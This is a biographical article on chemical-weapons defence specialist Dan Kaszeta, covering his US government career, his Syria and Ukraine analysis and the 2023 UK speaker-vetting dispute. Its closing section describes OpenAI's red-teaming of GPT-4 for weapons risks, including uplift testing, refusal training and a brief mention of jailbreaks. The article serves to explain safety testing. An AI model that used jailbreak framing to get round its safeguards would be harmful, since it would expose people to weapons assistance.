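# Dan Kaszeta: a career in chemical weapons defence, and work on AI risk

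## What did Dan Kaszeta do before becoming a public expert?

Dan Kaszeta is a London-based specialist in defence against chemical, biological and radiological weapons. He began as an officer in the US Army's Chemical Corps, which is responsible for defence against such weapons, then worked at the White House complex for 12 years. Since 2011 he has been an independent consultant and author in Britain. He is an associate fellow of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, named him among the outside experts who had tested its model GPT-4 before release.

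Readers interested in AI might want to know about Kaszeta's earlier jobs because of his work on GPT-4. Companies that build large language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text) worry that a model could help somebody make a poison or spread a disease. Judging whether a particular answer would help is hard without knowing how chemical and biological weapons work and why they so often fail, and few people outside government know much about either. Kaszeta learned most of this on the job between 1991 and 2008.

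Nearly everything on the public record about those years comes from Kaszeta himself. His first-person biography on the bookselling site AbeBooks, *Dan Kaszeta*, gives the fullest list of his posts. The think tank RUSI's profile, also titled *Dan Kaszeta*, covers much of the same material in the third person. The most detailed source is The Security Circle's *EP 066 Dan Kaszeta*, a 2023 podcast interview in which he talks at length and off the cuff about events two and three decades old. The podcast's introduction repeats the RUSI profile almost word for word, so it doesn't independently confirm the profile.

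### CBRN defence

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. CBRN defence is the work of keeping people alive when somebody uses a weapon of one of these kinds, or when an accident releases something comparably dangerous. It includes detection, which means finding out what is in the air or on a surface and whether an alarm is false. Protection means masks, suits, filtered air and medicines. Decontamination removes the substance from skin, vehicles and buildings, or neutralises it where it lies. Planners decide beforehand who needs which equipment, where casualties will go and who gives the orders.

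None of this requires making a weapon, though a defender has to understand what an attacker could do. A Chemical Corps officer learns how sarin behaves and what it does to the body. Chemists and weapons designers were responsible for producing it and for engineering munitions that spread it reliably.

Sarin and Novichok, the Russian poison used in Salisbury in 2018, are both nerve agents. MRIGlobal, an American research institute, classes nerve agents as acetylcholinesterase inhibitors. Acetylcholine carries signals from nerves to muscles, and the enzyme acetylcholinesterase normally clears it away after each signal. When a nerve agent blocks the enzyme, the signal never switches off and the victim may stop breathing. Kaszeta told The Security Circle that sarin is a liquid, despite the phrase "sarin gas".

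A precursor is a chemical used to make another chemical. Many precursors of chemical weapons also have ordinary industrial uses, so governments license and track those they cannot ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its member states to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, enforces the treaty, largely by checking states' declarations and inspecting their sites.

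### Education and military service

Kaszeta came to chemical weapons defence by accident. He studied at Texas Christian University from 1987 to 1991 on an Army scholarship. He told The Security Circle that the Army had wanted a scientist or an engineer but changed its mind when he offered to learn Russian. He majored in political science and minored in Russian. As a student, he trained with an Army Reserve intelligence unit and expected a commission in military intelligence.

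In December 1990 the Army assigned him to the Chemical Corps instead. American forces were then massing to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and by his account the Army had neglected its chemical defences for about five years and was somewhat panicked. His class at the Army Chemical School included at least one other Russian linguist. He jokes that the Army reasoned that anyone clever enough to learn Russian in four years could learn chemical weapons in six months. During the course he handled sarin in gloves and helped to inventory stocks of it, and he graduated with honours.

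Kaszeta's second degree, a master's from George Washington University, was in international affairs. He therefore has no degree in chemistry, and his technical knowledge comes from military courses, later government training and a great deal of reading. That is a respectable education in hazards and emergency response, but a chemist would be a better source on the finer points of synthesis.

RUSI calls Kaszeta's active service in the US Army "brief", and he says he left as soon as he could because the Army was shrinking after the Cold War. By his own count, he then spent a total of 16 years as a reservist. He started in the Army Reserve and later moved to Maryland's National Guard, where he became a captain. Reservists train on occasional weekends and hold civilian jobs the rest of the time, so this amounts to much less than 16 years of full-time service. His civilian jobs were also in CBRN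 defence, so his experience in each role helped him in the other. There is little independent evidence of his Army service. Rowe (2019), in *Salisbury views at Olympia Expo*, a report for a British security trade magazine, calls him a "former US Army man" and a consultant on chemical weapons, but doesn't describe what he did in the Army.

Kaszeta also describes himself as a founding member of "one of the first Civil Support Teams", National Guard units that respond to incidents involving CBRN weapons. NGAUS, the National Guard's association, traces them to a 1998 directive from President Clinton, which created ten teams called Rapid Assessment and Initial Detection; the later name stressed that they work under civilian authority. A team has 22 full-time members. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, its task is to reach a scene fast, help the local incident commander work out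 what has happened and how far it extends, give technical advice, and help bring in further state and federal forces. Cox (2024), in *32nd Civil Support Team conducts joint exercise with civilian partners*, describes an exercise at a railway yard in South Baltimore in which Maryland's team had to identify a reported hazardous material, test it and limit people's exposure.

Kaszeta's claim to have been a "founding member" of a rapid assessment team is plausible but unconfirmed, because he does not name the team or say what he did in it. He most likely means Maryland's team, given where he served. Maryland was not among the ten states in DVIDS's *States Chosen for Rapid Assessment Teams*, and HMP Global Learning Network's *Watching Our Backs at Home* (2005) puts the authorisation of further teams about a year after the first ten, so Maryland's team was early but not in the original batch. The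 teams were also full-time units, and Kaszeta had a full-time job at the White House in those years. He could well have helped to set one up as a part-time officer, and that may be all "founding member" means.

### The White House and the Secret Service

Kaszeta applied to the CIA and the FBI in the early 1990s, but neither hired him. He became a Pentagon contractor, working on chemical and biological defence and, as he remembers it, making a lot of PowerPoint slides. In March 1995 the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway, and Kaszeta was the only person in his office who knew much about it. He was promoted. Jobs also opened elsewhere in Washington as federal agencies began to treat chemical and biological terrorism as a real possibility, and he applied for every one he could find.

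The White House Military Office, which provides military support to the president, hired Kaszeta in early 1996. RUSI gives his title as Disaster Preparedness Advisor and says he was responsible for chemical and biological preparedness and training for the office of the president. Kaszeta says he was the CBRN adviser and managed the emergency plans programme. He was a Defense Department civil servant on loan, not a political appointee, so he stayed when George W. Bush succeeded Clinton in 2001. He worked in an office block across the street from the White House.

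The post mattered most for what it let him learn. He told The Security Circle that he had arrived knowing less than he thought, with little guidance, and set out to learn more. A call from the White House would get him onto almost any training course, and he could order classified manuals from the vault. He asked leading specialists for an hour of their time, talked to a Russian biologist who had defected, and sought out retired Americans who had made chemical and biological weapons for the US government.

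Kaszeta gives a sceptical account of why the United States abandoned those weapons. President Nixon ended the biological programme in 1969 after reviewing it. The country kept its chemical arsenal to bargain with Moscow, but the arsenal's military use had been fading since the mid-1960s, because it depended on the weather while conventional weapons kept getting cheaper and more precise. Kaszeta said the Army was paying five times as much for something that worked one day in four, but those figures were rhetorical and he offered no source for them. Long before anybody asked him about AI, he believed that these weapons disappoint the people who invest in them.

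The largest test of the job came in the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores began to arrive at news organisations and the US Senate, weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Anthrax Letters* reports that FBI investigators believe there were four letters, two postmarked in September and two, carrying a more potent form of anthrax, postmarked in October. According to the U.S. Postal Inspection Service, five people died and 17 others fell ill.

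RUSI's profile describes Kaszeta as "heavily involved" in the responses to both the September 11 attacks and the anthrax attacks. This is plausible, since he was the White House's adviser on biological preparedness at the time. But the profile does not say what he did, and in the interview he only briefly calls it an interesting period. He still cannot discuss some of his work from those years. This evidence is not enough to credit him with any particular decision or finding in the anthrax response.

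Kaszeta applied to the Secret Service in May 2001, but the September attacks froze its hiring and he did not move there until May 2002. The agency protects the president and other leaders, and it also investigates counterfeiting and financial crime. Kaszeta was never one of its agents. He writes in *The Trump Assassination Attempt* (2024) that his title was "senior physical security specialist", and he carried a badge and a pistol but had no more power of arrest than any other citizen. Many of the service's staff are not agents. ASIS International's *The Tech Advance* puts the service at roughly 3,200 special agents, 1,300 uniformed officers, and more than 2,000 technical, professional and administrative staff.

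He belonged to the Technical Security Division's HAMMER (Hazardous Agent Mitigation and Medical Emergency Response) team. Four or five people from the team travelled with the president in case of a chemical, biological or radiological attack. He spent most of his first year in training, which included a course that qualified him as an emergency medical technician. In *What I Learned Backstage* (Kaszeta, 2024), he recalls travelling for more than 200 days in 2004 alone, during President Bush's re-election campaign, mostly ahead of the president or behind him in the motorcade. He summed up the work on the podcast as an awful lot of sitting in a black van doing nothing.

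Kaszeta compares protection to an onion because no single layer stops every attack. Deterrence and intelligence form the outer layers. The inner layers include crowd screening, explosives searches, armoured cars and specialist teams such as his own. Medical plans and evacuation routes are at the centre, for when everything else has failed. Limited money and fatigue weaken the layers, especially for anyone less important than a sitting president. A chemical defence specialist in that system spends a great deal of time in airports and hotel rooms and with local police forces, and very little on chemistry.

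There is little reason to doubt that Kaszeta held both White House jobs, although the evidence is again his own word and a RUSI profile that reads as though he supplied it. He names the offices, the team and the dates, his accounts from different years agree, and many former colleagues could contradict him. Outsiders cannot check how well he did the work or how much of the planning was his.

### Smiths Detection and Strongpoint Security

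Kaszeta moved to London in 2008 and looked for work in corporate security, but companies were cutting those departments because of the financial crisis. The good offer came from Smiths Detection, in the field he had been trying to leave. The company makes equipment that finds chemical agents, explosives and other threats. According to RUSI's *Detection technologies meet ever-changing threats*, its British parent, Smiths Group, formed the business by adding a maker of explosives detectors and a maker of X-ray scanners to its existing military work on chemical and biological agents.

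According to RUSI, Kaszeta managed the firm's chemical warfare detection business in Central and Eastern Europe from 2008 to 2011, though he told The Security Circle that he was a sales representative. Either way, his customers were governments deciding how much to spend on defending against an attack that might never come. After three years he was tired of selling hardware and thought he would try selling ideas.

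He left to start Strongpoint Security, a consultancy. RUSI dates his independent work from 2011, which suggests he founded the company that year. Britain's official company register, in Companies House's *Company Overview for STRONGPOINT SECURITY LIMITED (07629266)*, lists Kaszeta as its only active "person with significant control", the legal term for someone who owns or directs a substantial share of a business. The entry is dated May 2016, when Britain had only just begun to require such entries, so the date doesn't indicate the company's age. The entry also doesn't show how much business the company does.

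The trade directory *Explosives and chemical detection companies* describes Strongpoint as a small security and defence consultancy. Security Buyer's *Swedish CBRN Academy, Swedish Rescue Training Centre And Lutra Associates Limited Team* reports on one of its contracts, a course for the national security forces of a NATO country that did not want to be named. Strongpoint and its partners taught bodyguards to assess a CBRN threat and reduce the risk beforehand, and to protect and decontaminate the person they were guarding if an attack happened. Kaszeta had done similar work for the Secret Service. The article quotes him as Strongpoint's managing director, but it reads like a press release, and its praise for the training comes from a business partner.

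Kaszeta told The Security Circle that this kind of consulting pays reasonably well in a good year and almost nothing in a bad one. He filled the gaps with part-time jobs and writing.

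## How did Kaszeta become a public authority on chemical weapons?

Kaszeta's reputation came more from his writing than from his consulting. His writing began to reach a wide audience in late 2013, when he joined an argument over who had carried out a sarin attack in Syria.

### The Ghouta attack

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin landed in Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) puts the death toll at roughly 1,400, though estimates vary a good deal. A United Nations mission led by the Swedish chemical weapons expert Åke Sellström had arrived in Damascus three days earlier to investigate previous allegations. According to *Denying the obvious*, a series of articles on Al-Bab, a website about the Arab world, the mission turned to Ghouta and reported "clear and convincing evidence" of rockets containing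 sarin. This answered those who had suggested that no chemical attack had taken place, but it did not settle who had fired the rockets, because the mission had no mandate to assign blame.

In December 2013, Kaszeta suggested that hexamine, an ordinary industrial chemical found in the mission's samples, might be the "smoking gun". He made the argument on Brown Moses, the blog of the British investigator Eliot Higgins, and the New York Times reported his analysis four days later.

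Hexamine is not a usual ingredient of sarin, so Kaszeta took it as a sign of a particular maker's recipe. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention after the attack and had to declare what was in its weapons programme. In a 2014 article, *The chemical fingerprint of Assad's war crimes*, Kaszeta pointed to 80 tons of hexamine on a list of the programme's less dangerous chemicals, which contractors were to dispose of. Hexamine was therefore present both at the scene and in the government's stores, and he wrote that this "strongly indicates" that government forces carried out the attack. Sellström took up the point too, which gave it far more weight than a blog post would normally have.

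Two well-known Americans questioned the White House's account of who was to blame. Seymour Hersh, an investigative reporter, argued in the London Review of Books that the Obama administration had used its intelligence selectively and that a jihadist rebel group could also have made sarin. Theodore Postol, a weapons specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the rocket expert Richard Lloyd estimated that the rockets could fly about two kilometres, too short a distance for a launch from the part of central Damascus that the White House had implicated. Postol also disputed the hexamine argument. People use hexamine in camping fuel and to make explosives, so traces of it at a blast site need not come from sarin.

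The range estimate weakened the White House's map more than the case against the Syrian government, because government forces also held ground much closer to the places that were hit. Hersh relied heavily on unnamed officials. His theory also required a rebel group to make sarin in quantity, which Aum Shinrikyo had struggled to do despite having plenty of money and trained chemists. Hexamine's other uses are a fair objection to the traces taken alone, but they don't explain why Syria listed it with its chemical weapons programme. Kaszeta and Postol also argued over whether an online commentator Postol had consulted was a reliable source, which had little bearing on the chemistry.

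The term "smoking gun" was still too strong. A shared ingredient linked the sarin to the government's recipe but didn't establish who fired the rockets, because rebels using a captured stock would have left the same traces. Kaszeta's conclusion also depended on the evidence about the rockets, the amount of sarin and the positions of the two sides.

Later findings mostly support him. In early 2014 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that the attackers probably had access to the Syrian military's stockpile. According to Al-Bab, OPCW investigators later considered other explanations before holding government forces responsible for attacks at Ltamenah in 2017. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary, *Chemical weapons and security threats*, states that OPCW investigations proved Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. None of those OPCW cases concerns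 Ghouta, but they make it much harder to regard Ghouta as out of character. A criminal complaint described in Open Society Justice Initiative's *Eastern and Western Ghouta Sarin Attack* (2020) directly blames the government for Ghouta, but it presents only one side's case.

More evidence has come out since Assad fell in December 2024. Flatoff reports that Syria's new government promised to help the OPCW, and that inspectors then found undeclared chemical weapons, including rockets similar to those used at Ghouta. The OPCW (2026) believes that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the old programme. By its spring report, it had visited 20 of them and collected about 6,000 documents, and Syrian officials had handed over another 34 boxes of papers. Investigators could eventually use those papers to find out who gave the orders, which they cannot learn from chemical traces.

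The Syrian work also gave Kaszeta a regular outlet in Bellingcat, a website Higgins founded in 2014 to investigate conflicts using publicly available evidence. Kaszeta's AbeBooks biography describes him as a contributor. Bellingcat returned to the Syrian case in *What We Know About Hexamine and Syria's Sarin*. Kaszeta was unusually useful to reporters because he had handled sarin, no longer worked for a government, and was willing to argue in public.

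### Chemical weapons in Ukraine

In Syria Kaszeta had pressed for a conclusion. In Ukraine he more often told people to wait for one.

In April 2022 Ukrainian soldiers in the besieged city of Mariupol reported that a drone had dropped an unknown substance on them, and some commentators suspected a nerve agent. RUSI's *The evidence for Russia's use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2022) reproduces Kaszeta's response on Twitter. He wrote that there was little to go on except second-hand and third-hand reports of a few soldiers who were sick but alive. They had trouble breathing and poor coordination. He thought these symptoms revealed little, and that people who diagnosed a nerve agent from them were "way off". He added that fires and explosions can release harmful chemicals even when nobody has used a chemical weapon.

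That caution has held up well. Nearly four years later, *Russia still using chemical weapons in battle, experts say* (Campbell, 2026) quoted Alex Younger, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, as saying Russia did not seem to have gone back to "classic chemical weapons" in Ukraine.

Police forces may use tear gas, but the Chemical Weapons Convention bans it as a method of warfare. Soldiers use it to drive opponents out of trenches and into the open, where other weapons can kill them. On 1 May 2024 the US State Department announced that Russia had used tear gas in this way, as well as chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Rozei (2024) reports in *U.S. Accuses Russia of Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* that the department called the use of these chemicals "not an isolated incident" and that Washington imposed new sanctions.

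According to RUSI's *Is Russia using chemical weapons in Ukraine?* (2024), Kaszeta told The Times in July 2024 that Russia had very likely committed war crimes with tear gas. He doubted the claims about chloropicrin because the liquid soaks into uniforms and soil, so samples should be easy to get. He did not rule out that somebody had used it somewhere, but nobody had yet sent him convincing evidence.

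He was right about tear gas. That November the OPCW (2024) published its first report on samples from Ukraine. A grenade and soil from the front line contained CS, the most common tear gas. The OPCW (2025) then confirmed CS in connection with three more incidents, all in October 2024, and a third report followed in June 2025. Two of Kaszeta's RUSI colleagues, Lennie Phillips and Gareth Williams, pointed out in RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* that in the first report the OPCW had neither decided whether anyone had used the CS as a weapon nor named a culprit.

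Ukraine has since tried to fill that gap. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes an investigation that Ukraine carried out with the OPCW's help. In the resulting 79-page report, Ukraine blames Russian troops for a 2024 attack, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026). The OPCW judged that Ukraine had handled the evidence to OPCW standards, which does not amount to endorsing the conclusion. Russia's envoy replied that the report rests on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Russian diplomats had earlier told the state news agency TASS that the OPCW's reports on Ukraine had no real basis.

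Kaszeta's doubt about chloropicrin now looks less justified. On 4 July 2025, the Dutch and German intelligence services published a joint warning that Russia was using chemical weapons more intensively (Herman and Ruhaven-Engelsen, *Russia's Use of Chemical Weapons*). Campbell reports that the services found growing use of chloropicrin and described the use of such weapons as "commonplace". Three governments have now made the accusation, and it is hard to believe that all three are mistaken.

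The samples Kaszeta asked for, however, are still missing from the public record. When Ukraine (2026) summed up the OPCW's three visits in March, it alleged more than 12,500 incidents involving hazardous chemicals, but it cited laboratory confirmation of CS and not of chloropicrin. His question about the missing liquid is as valid as it was in 2024. But intelligence services may hold intercepts or captured documents that they never show to outside experts, so an analyst who waits for public samples will sometimes reach the right conclusion late. Russia has probably used chloropicrin, and Kaszeta was probably too sceptical, though he said openly what would change his mind.

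### The RUSI fellowship and the books

By the time of the war in Ukraine, journalists usually introduced Kaszeta by his link with RUSI, where he was an associate fellow. Associate fellows are outside experts who supplement RUSI's own researchers, often while holding a main job elsewhere. One example is Mariana Budjeryn, a senior researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (RUSI, *Dr Mariana Budjeryn*). The affiliation shows that RUSI respects their expertise, but their opinions don't represent the institute's.

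The starting date of 2021 comes from a draft Wikipedia article that a reviewer declined in February 2025. The draft is a weak source, but its date is consistent with Kaszeta's recollection that he spoke at a conference on RUSI's behalf in 2021. It is doubtful whether he still holds the title in late 2026. In March 2026 his RUSI profile was still online but showed no title under his name, whereas Budjeryn's does. RUSI's page *Chemical and Biological Threats* also did not include him among its three experts. These omissions may only reflect an untidy website, but the fellowships can also run for fixed terms. RUSI appointed one distinguished fellow for an initial three years. The safest description is that Kaszeta became an associate fellow in about 2021 and was still speaking as a RUSI expert in July 2024.

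His books are a more lasting part of his reputation. Wiley published *CBRN and Hazmat Incidents at Major Public Events* in 2012 and a second edition in 2022. "Hazmat" means hazardous materials. The book is a practical manual for people who plan security at events such as summits and Olympic Games. It treats deliberate attacks and accidental releases together because both leave planners with contaminated people, frightened crowds and too few specialists. It draws on the kind of work he did at the Secret Service.

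*Toxic* (Hurst, 2020), written for general readers, follows nerve agents from their discovery in Nazi Germany through the Cold War arms race to the Novichok attack in Salisbury. Nazi Germany manufactured the agents but never used them in battle. Their victims included poorly protected soldiers in the Iran–Iraq war, commuters in Tokyo, Syrian civilians and the targets of assassins. This history supports Kaszeta's earlier scepticism about the weapons' military value.

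Kaszeta has written with some pride that both Nature and the London Review of Books have reviewed his work, which is unusual for a specialist in this field. The London Review of Books had earlier published Hersh's articles on Ghouta.

*The Forest Brotherhood* (Hurst, 2023) is Kaszeta's history of the Baltic partisans who resisted Nazi and Soviet occupation, many of whom fought on from the forests for years after 1945. Hurst's author note mentions his Lithuanian ancestry and long study of Baltic history. He was a writer-in-residence at Gladstone's Library in Wales in 2024, and the same draft Wikipedia article reports that he became a fellow of the Royal Historical Society that year. These history credentials add little to his authority on chemical weapons.

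Kaszeta says on his crowdfunding page that he has written four books, but his RUSI profile lists three. He may be counting the second edition of the manual separately. As of March 2026, the newest book listed on the profile was *The Forest Brotherhood*.

### The 2023 conference ban

Kaszeta became known well beyond his field because of a talk he did not give. In January 2023 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (DSTL), an agency of Britain's Ministry of Defence, invited him to speak that May in London at the 25th Chemical Weapons Demilitarisation Conference, which is about destroying chemical weapons. He planned to discuss where such work might be needed in future, and joked afterwards that his most controversial remark would have been that nobody really knows what is going on in North Korea.

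In early April a DSTL official withdrew the invitation by email. Kaszeta (2023) published the email in *I Was Cancelled by Sunak's Government For Criticising Them on Twitter*. The official explained that Cabinet Office rules from 2022 required checking speakers' social media for criticism of government officials or policy, and that the check on Kaszeta had found some. The official also wrote that the decision was "not because we do not value your technical insight".

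DSTL did not tell him which posts it objected to. According to the BBC's *Weapons expert cut from government event due to Twitter posts*, his account poked fun at Liz Truss, the former prime minister, opposed Brexit and criticised asylum policy. He was also a member of the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party. Edward Lucas, a columnist and Liberal Democrat parliamentary candidate, first told the story in The Times without naming him. Kaszeta then went public on BBC television on 22 May, the evening before he was due to attend.

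The government gave several explanations for excluding Kaszeta from the technical conference. It first told the BBC that it checked speakers to ensure a "balanced and constructive discussion" of its policies. The Cabinet Office told The Independent that the email was wrongly worded and sent in error, and that the decision rested on different guidance. In legal letters, government lawyers at first cited 2021 guidance for civil service diversity networks. They later admitted that DSTL staff had relied on unpublished 2022 guidance for events inside the Cabinet Office. This sequence comes from *Government axes guidance* (2023) by Leigh Day, Kaszeta's lawyers.

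In 2021 the Home Office had cancelled a lecture by a Cambridge academic over a tweet about the home secretary's family background. According to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office officials told to check speakers' social media for 'problematic' comments*, the Cabinet Office said it wanted a proper process for inviting speakers and would not tolerate discriminatory behaviour. Few people would object to a government declining to pay a speaker who promotes hatred, but the rules went much further. Leigh Day's *Leading experts urge data watchdog to investigate “covert” and “discriminatory” checks* (2024) describes how officials were told to search up to five years of posts and internet results for criticism of the government or the prime minister, and to record what they found.

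Kaszeta began a legal challenge in June 2023, and supporters gave more than £5,000 in under 48 hours. His lawyers argued that the guidance discriminated against him for his beliefs, breached his rights to freedom of thought and expression, and broke data protection law. DSTL apologised on 7 July. The BBC's *Government apologises to barred weapons expert Dan Kaszeta* quotes the letter, in which the agency offered "sincere apologies" and blamed a "misapplication" of guidance meant only for Cabinet Office staff events. DSTL also wrote that it would not withdraw a speaker's invitation for criticising government policy, although its April email had given that reason for withdrawing Kaszeta's.

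Later that month Jeremy Quin, the Cabinet Office minister, withdrew both sets of guidance for review. In a written statement (Cabinet Office, 2023), he defended their original purpose, which was to keep people with extremist views from speaking at taxpayers' expense, but accepted that officials might have applied them inappropriately. The government never conceded that the guidance was unlawful (BBC, *Government to change controversial impartiality guidance on speakers*).

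Other departments turned out to have similar rules. In August 2023 Kaszeta announced in *End UK government blacklisting of private citizens* that the government had withdrawn 15 departmental policies. This was a practical victory, but it ended the court case. *The UK government's effort to blacklist critics* (2024), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, explains that without a policy in force, a judge had nothing left to review. No court has therefore ruled on whether the vetting was legal.

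The government had promised revised guidance by the autumn of 2023, but its review was still unfinished in December 2024. That month, Kaszeta and Ruth Swailes, an education specialist who had faced similar checks, asked the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, to investigate. Swailes had received a letter in May 2024 suggesting that the Department for Education was still vetting its speakers.

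## What part did Kaszeta play in testing GPT-4?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It thanks Dan Kaszeta and 40 other outside testers by name in the acknowledgements of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The list is alphabetical and gives no job titles, subjects or hours. OpenAI adds that taking part does not mean endorsing its policies or its plans for releasing the model.

This is good evidence that Kaszeta took part, because it comes from the company that ran the exercise. Beyond that, most of what can be said about his role is inferred from how the exercise worked.

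### How the exercise worked

OpenAI called the exercise red teaming, a term from military and security planning. It borrowed a definition of the term as a structured effort to find flaws in a plan, organisation or technical system, often by people who "adopt an attacker's mindset and methods". With a language model, this mostly means entering requests a malicious user might make and reporting the responses. OpenAI acknowledged that it used the term loosely. Some of the work was stress testing, which looks for unusual situations where a system fails even without an attack.

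The company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and engaged more than 50, in fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. *OpenAI’s red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen of the experts, reports that the testing lasted six months and that each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on it. Most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour, or roughly $1,000 to $4,000 in total.

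The testers used several versions of the model. The earliest would answer many requests that the public version refuses, and later ones had safeguards that OpenAI was still developing, so testers could check both what the model could do and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI first guessed where the risks were highest, had people test those areas, added safeguards and tested again.

OpenAI used the experts' recommendations and data to change the model's behaviour. For example, it added training data to make GPT-4 better at refusing requests for help in making dangerous chemicals. In part of the training, a version of GPT-4 graded the model's answers, using written rules to classify each one as, for example, a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or prohibited content. The model was then rewarded for refusing dangerous requests properly and for answering harmless ones, so that it would not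 learn to refuse everything. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for prohibited content. Some users could still get round the safeguards with carefully worded requests, known as jailbreaks.

### Why OpenAI wanted people who knew about weapons

Judging a model's answers about weapons takes specialist knowledge. GPT-4's answers were even harder to judge because the wrong ones often looked convincing and the longer ones were more likely to contain mistakes. Sifted, a news site covering European start-ups, reports that the team included chemistry experts to stop the model giving instructions for a chemical weapon.

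OpenAI says it chose people for their research or experience in the areas it wanted to test. It acknowledged that this favoured people with advanced degrees or industry experience, most of them with ties to English-speaking Western countries. It also thought its choices probably favoured the risks that already worried academics and AI companies. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester, according to Murgia.

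Kaszeta, an American in London with a master's degree and three decades in the field, fits this pattern. Unusually, though, he had spent much of his career on emergency planning and protection. Of the 14 testers the Financial Times lists as interviewees, 11 worked at universities, colleges or research institutes. His practical experience would help him judge how much difference a piece of information would make, which is a separate skill from knowing whether the chemistry is right.

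### What OpenAI concluded about weapons

OpenAI published its findings in a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The GPT-4 card came with the technical report and had about three pages on weapons. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge University, told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do*, that he had not seen anyone discuss these dangers in such detail for an actual system. Earlier policy papers had treated them as a future problem.

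The tests covered nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to let somebody acquire such a weapon. Besides information, an attacker needs materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licensing rules often make hard to get.

OpenAI was mainly concerned that the model could save an attacker time by finding public information that was hard to track down and explaining it in terms a non-expert could understand. Testers researched a set of questions with both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and finished faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours and without losing accuracy. OpenAI thought this would matter most to individuals and groups without formal scientific training. But many of the model's answers were too vague to use, impractical, or wrong in ways that could set an attacker back.

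The evidence that GPT-4 saved the testers time is limited. OpenAI did not publish how many questions they asked, how many people took part or how much time they saved on average, and Gaulkin writes that there was no rigorous comparison of speed. The testers were also experts who knew what to ask and could recognise a bad answer. A beginner might save an afternoon of searching, then lose weeks to a convincing mistake. The comparison justified a proper experiment, but it couldn't show how much the model would help a beginner. The testers also didn't try to estimate how likely anybody was to use the model to develop a weapon.

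Such an experiment measures what is usually called uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do with other available tools. A model that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to somebody who owns the textbook, even if its answers look alarming. In an early 2024 study of GPT-4 and biological threats, OpenAI stated the principle that researchers should measure the risk from AI as "improvement over existing resources". The company gave the experts in that study a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so that refusals could not hide what information the model could provide.

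Uplift also depends on who is using the model. By June 2025 OpenAI was particularly worried about "novice uplift", meaning help for people with limited scientific knowledge. Fortune (2025) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected some successors to the o3 model to reach the "high" risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. The reassuring parts of the 2023 system card therefore cannot be assumed to hold for models after GPT-4.

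### How other testers judged the model

The testers had different impressions of the model. Lauren Kahn, then a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about 10 hours on it, mostly using a version without the safety training. She examined military risks such as disinformation and hacking, and wanted to know whether GPT-4 was much more dangerous than Google. She told Gaulkin that she "didn't think it was that scary" and saw it as another tool for people who already meant harm. She was more concerned about the level of detail, telling Murgia that she had not expected such a thorough guide when she asked about cyberattacks, though the answers became considerably safer during the months of testing.

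Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, was more worried. He tested the model's chemistry and used plug-ins, which connect a model to outside sources such as scientific papers. White expected GPT-4 to make chemistry faster and more accurate for everyone, but he also saw a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry".

Kahn and White disagree less than these remarks suggest. Kahn was mostly judging the model on its own, and she said the question would need another look if somebody connected the model to other systems. White had done that, in a subject he knew far better than most users. His experience shows what a skilled chemist could do with the model and some extra tools, but it is weaker evidence of what an amateur could do.

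Two outside specialists thought the model did not solve the harder problems. Burden doubted that research was the biggest obstacle to getting such a weapon, although he worried about the time saved. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security institute, said the model did not seem to provide the scientific steps that come after obtaining the materials.

Many of the testers told Murgia that OpenAI had been rigorous. But OpenAI chose the testers, often paid them, and decided which of their findings to publish. Burden warned that internal testing can put an organisation under pressure to "shove things under the rug". There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with GPT-4, but readers of the system card cannot check the weapons findings.

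### Kaszeta's own part

There is no public account of what Kaszeta tested, how long he spent on it or what he found. Gaulkin mentions testers with expertise in chemical weapons and in verifying nuclear warheads, without naming them. Kaszeta fits the first description, and chemical weapons are the obvious subject for OpenAI to have asked him about. But he also knows about radiological hazards, security at public events and false claims of chemical attacks, and may have worked on any of these too.

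OpenAI does not attribute its weapons findings to individual testers, so none of them, including the improved refusals on dangerous chemicals, can be credited to Kaszeta. He is not among the 14 interviewees the Financial Times lists, so the figures for hours and pay, which come from those interviews, may not apply to him.

Kaszeta does not seem to have described the work himself. The closest he comes is in a 2024 article on AI and CBRN threats for European Security & Defence, where he mentions his "own experiments with AI" and writes that red teaming has shown "early promise", but does not say he had taken part in such an exercise. The experiments could have been part of his work for OpenAI, but he could just as easily have run them on a public chatbot.

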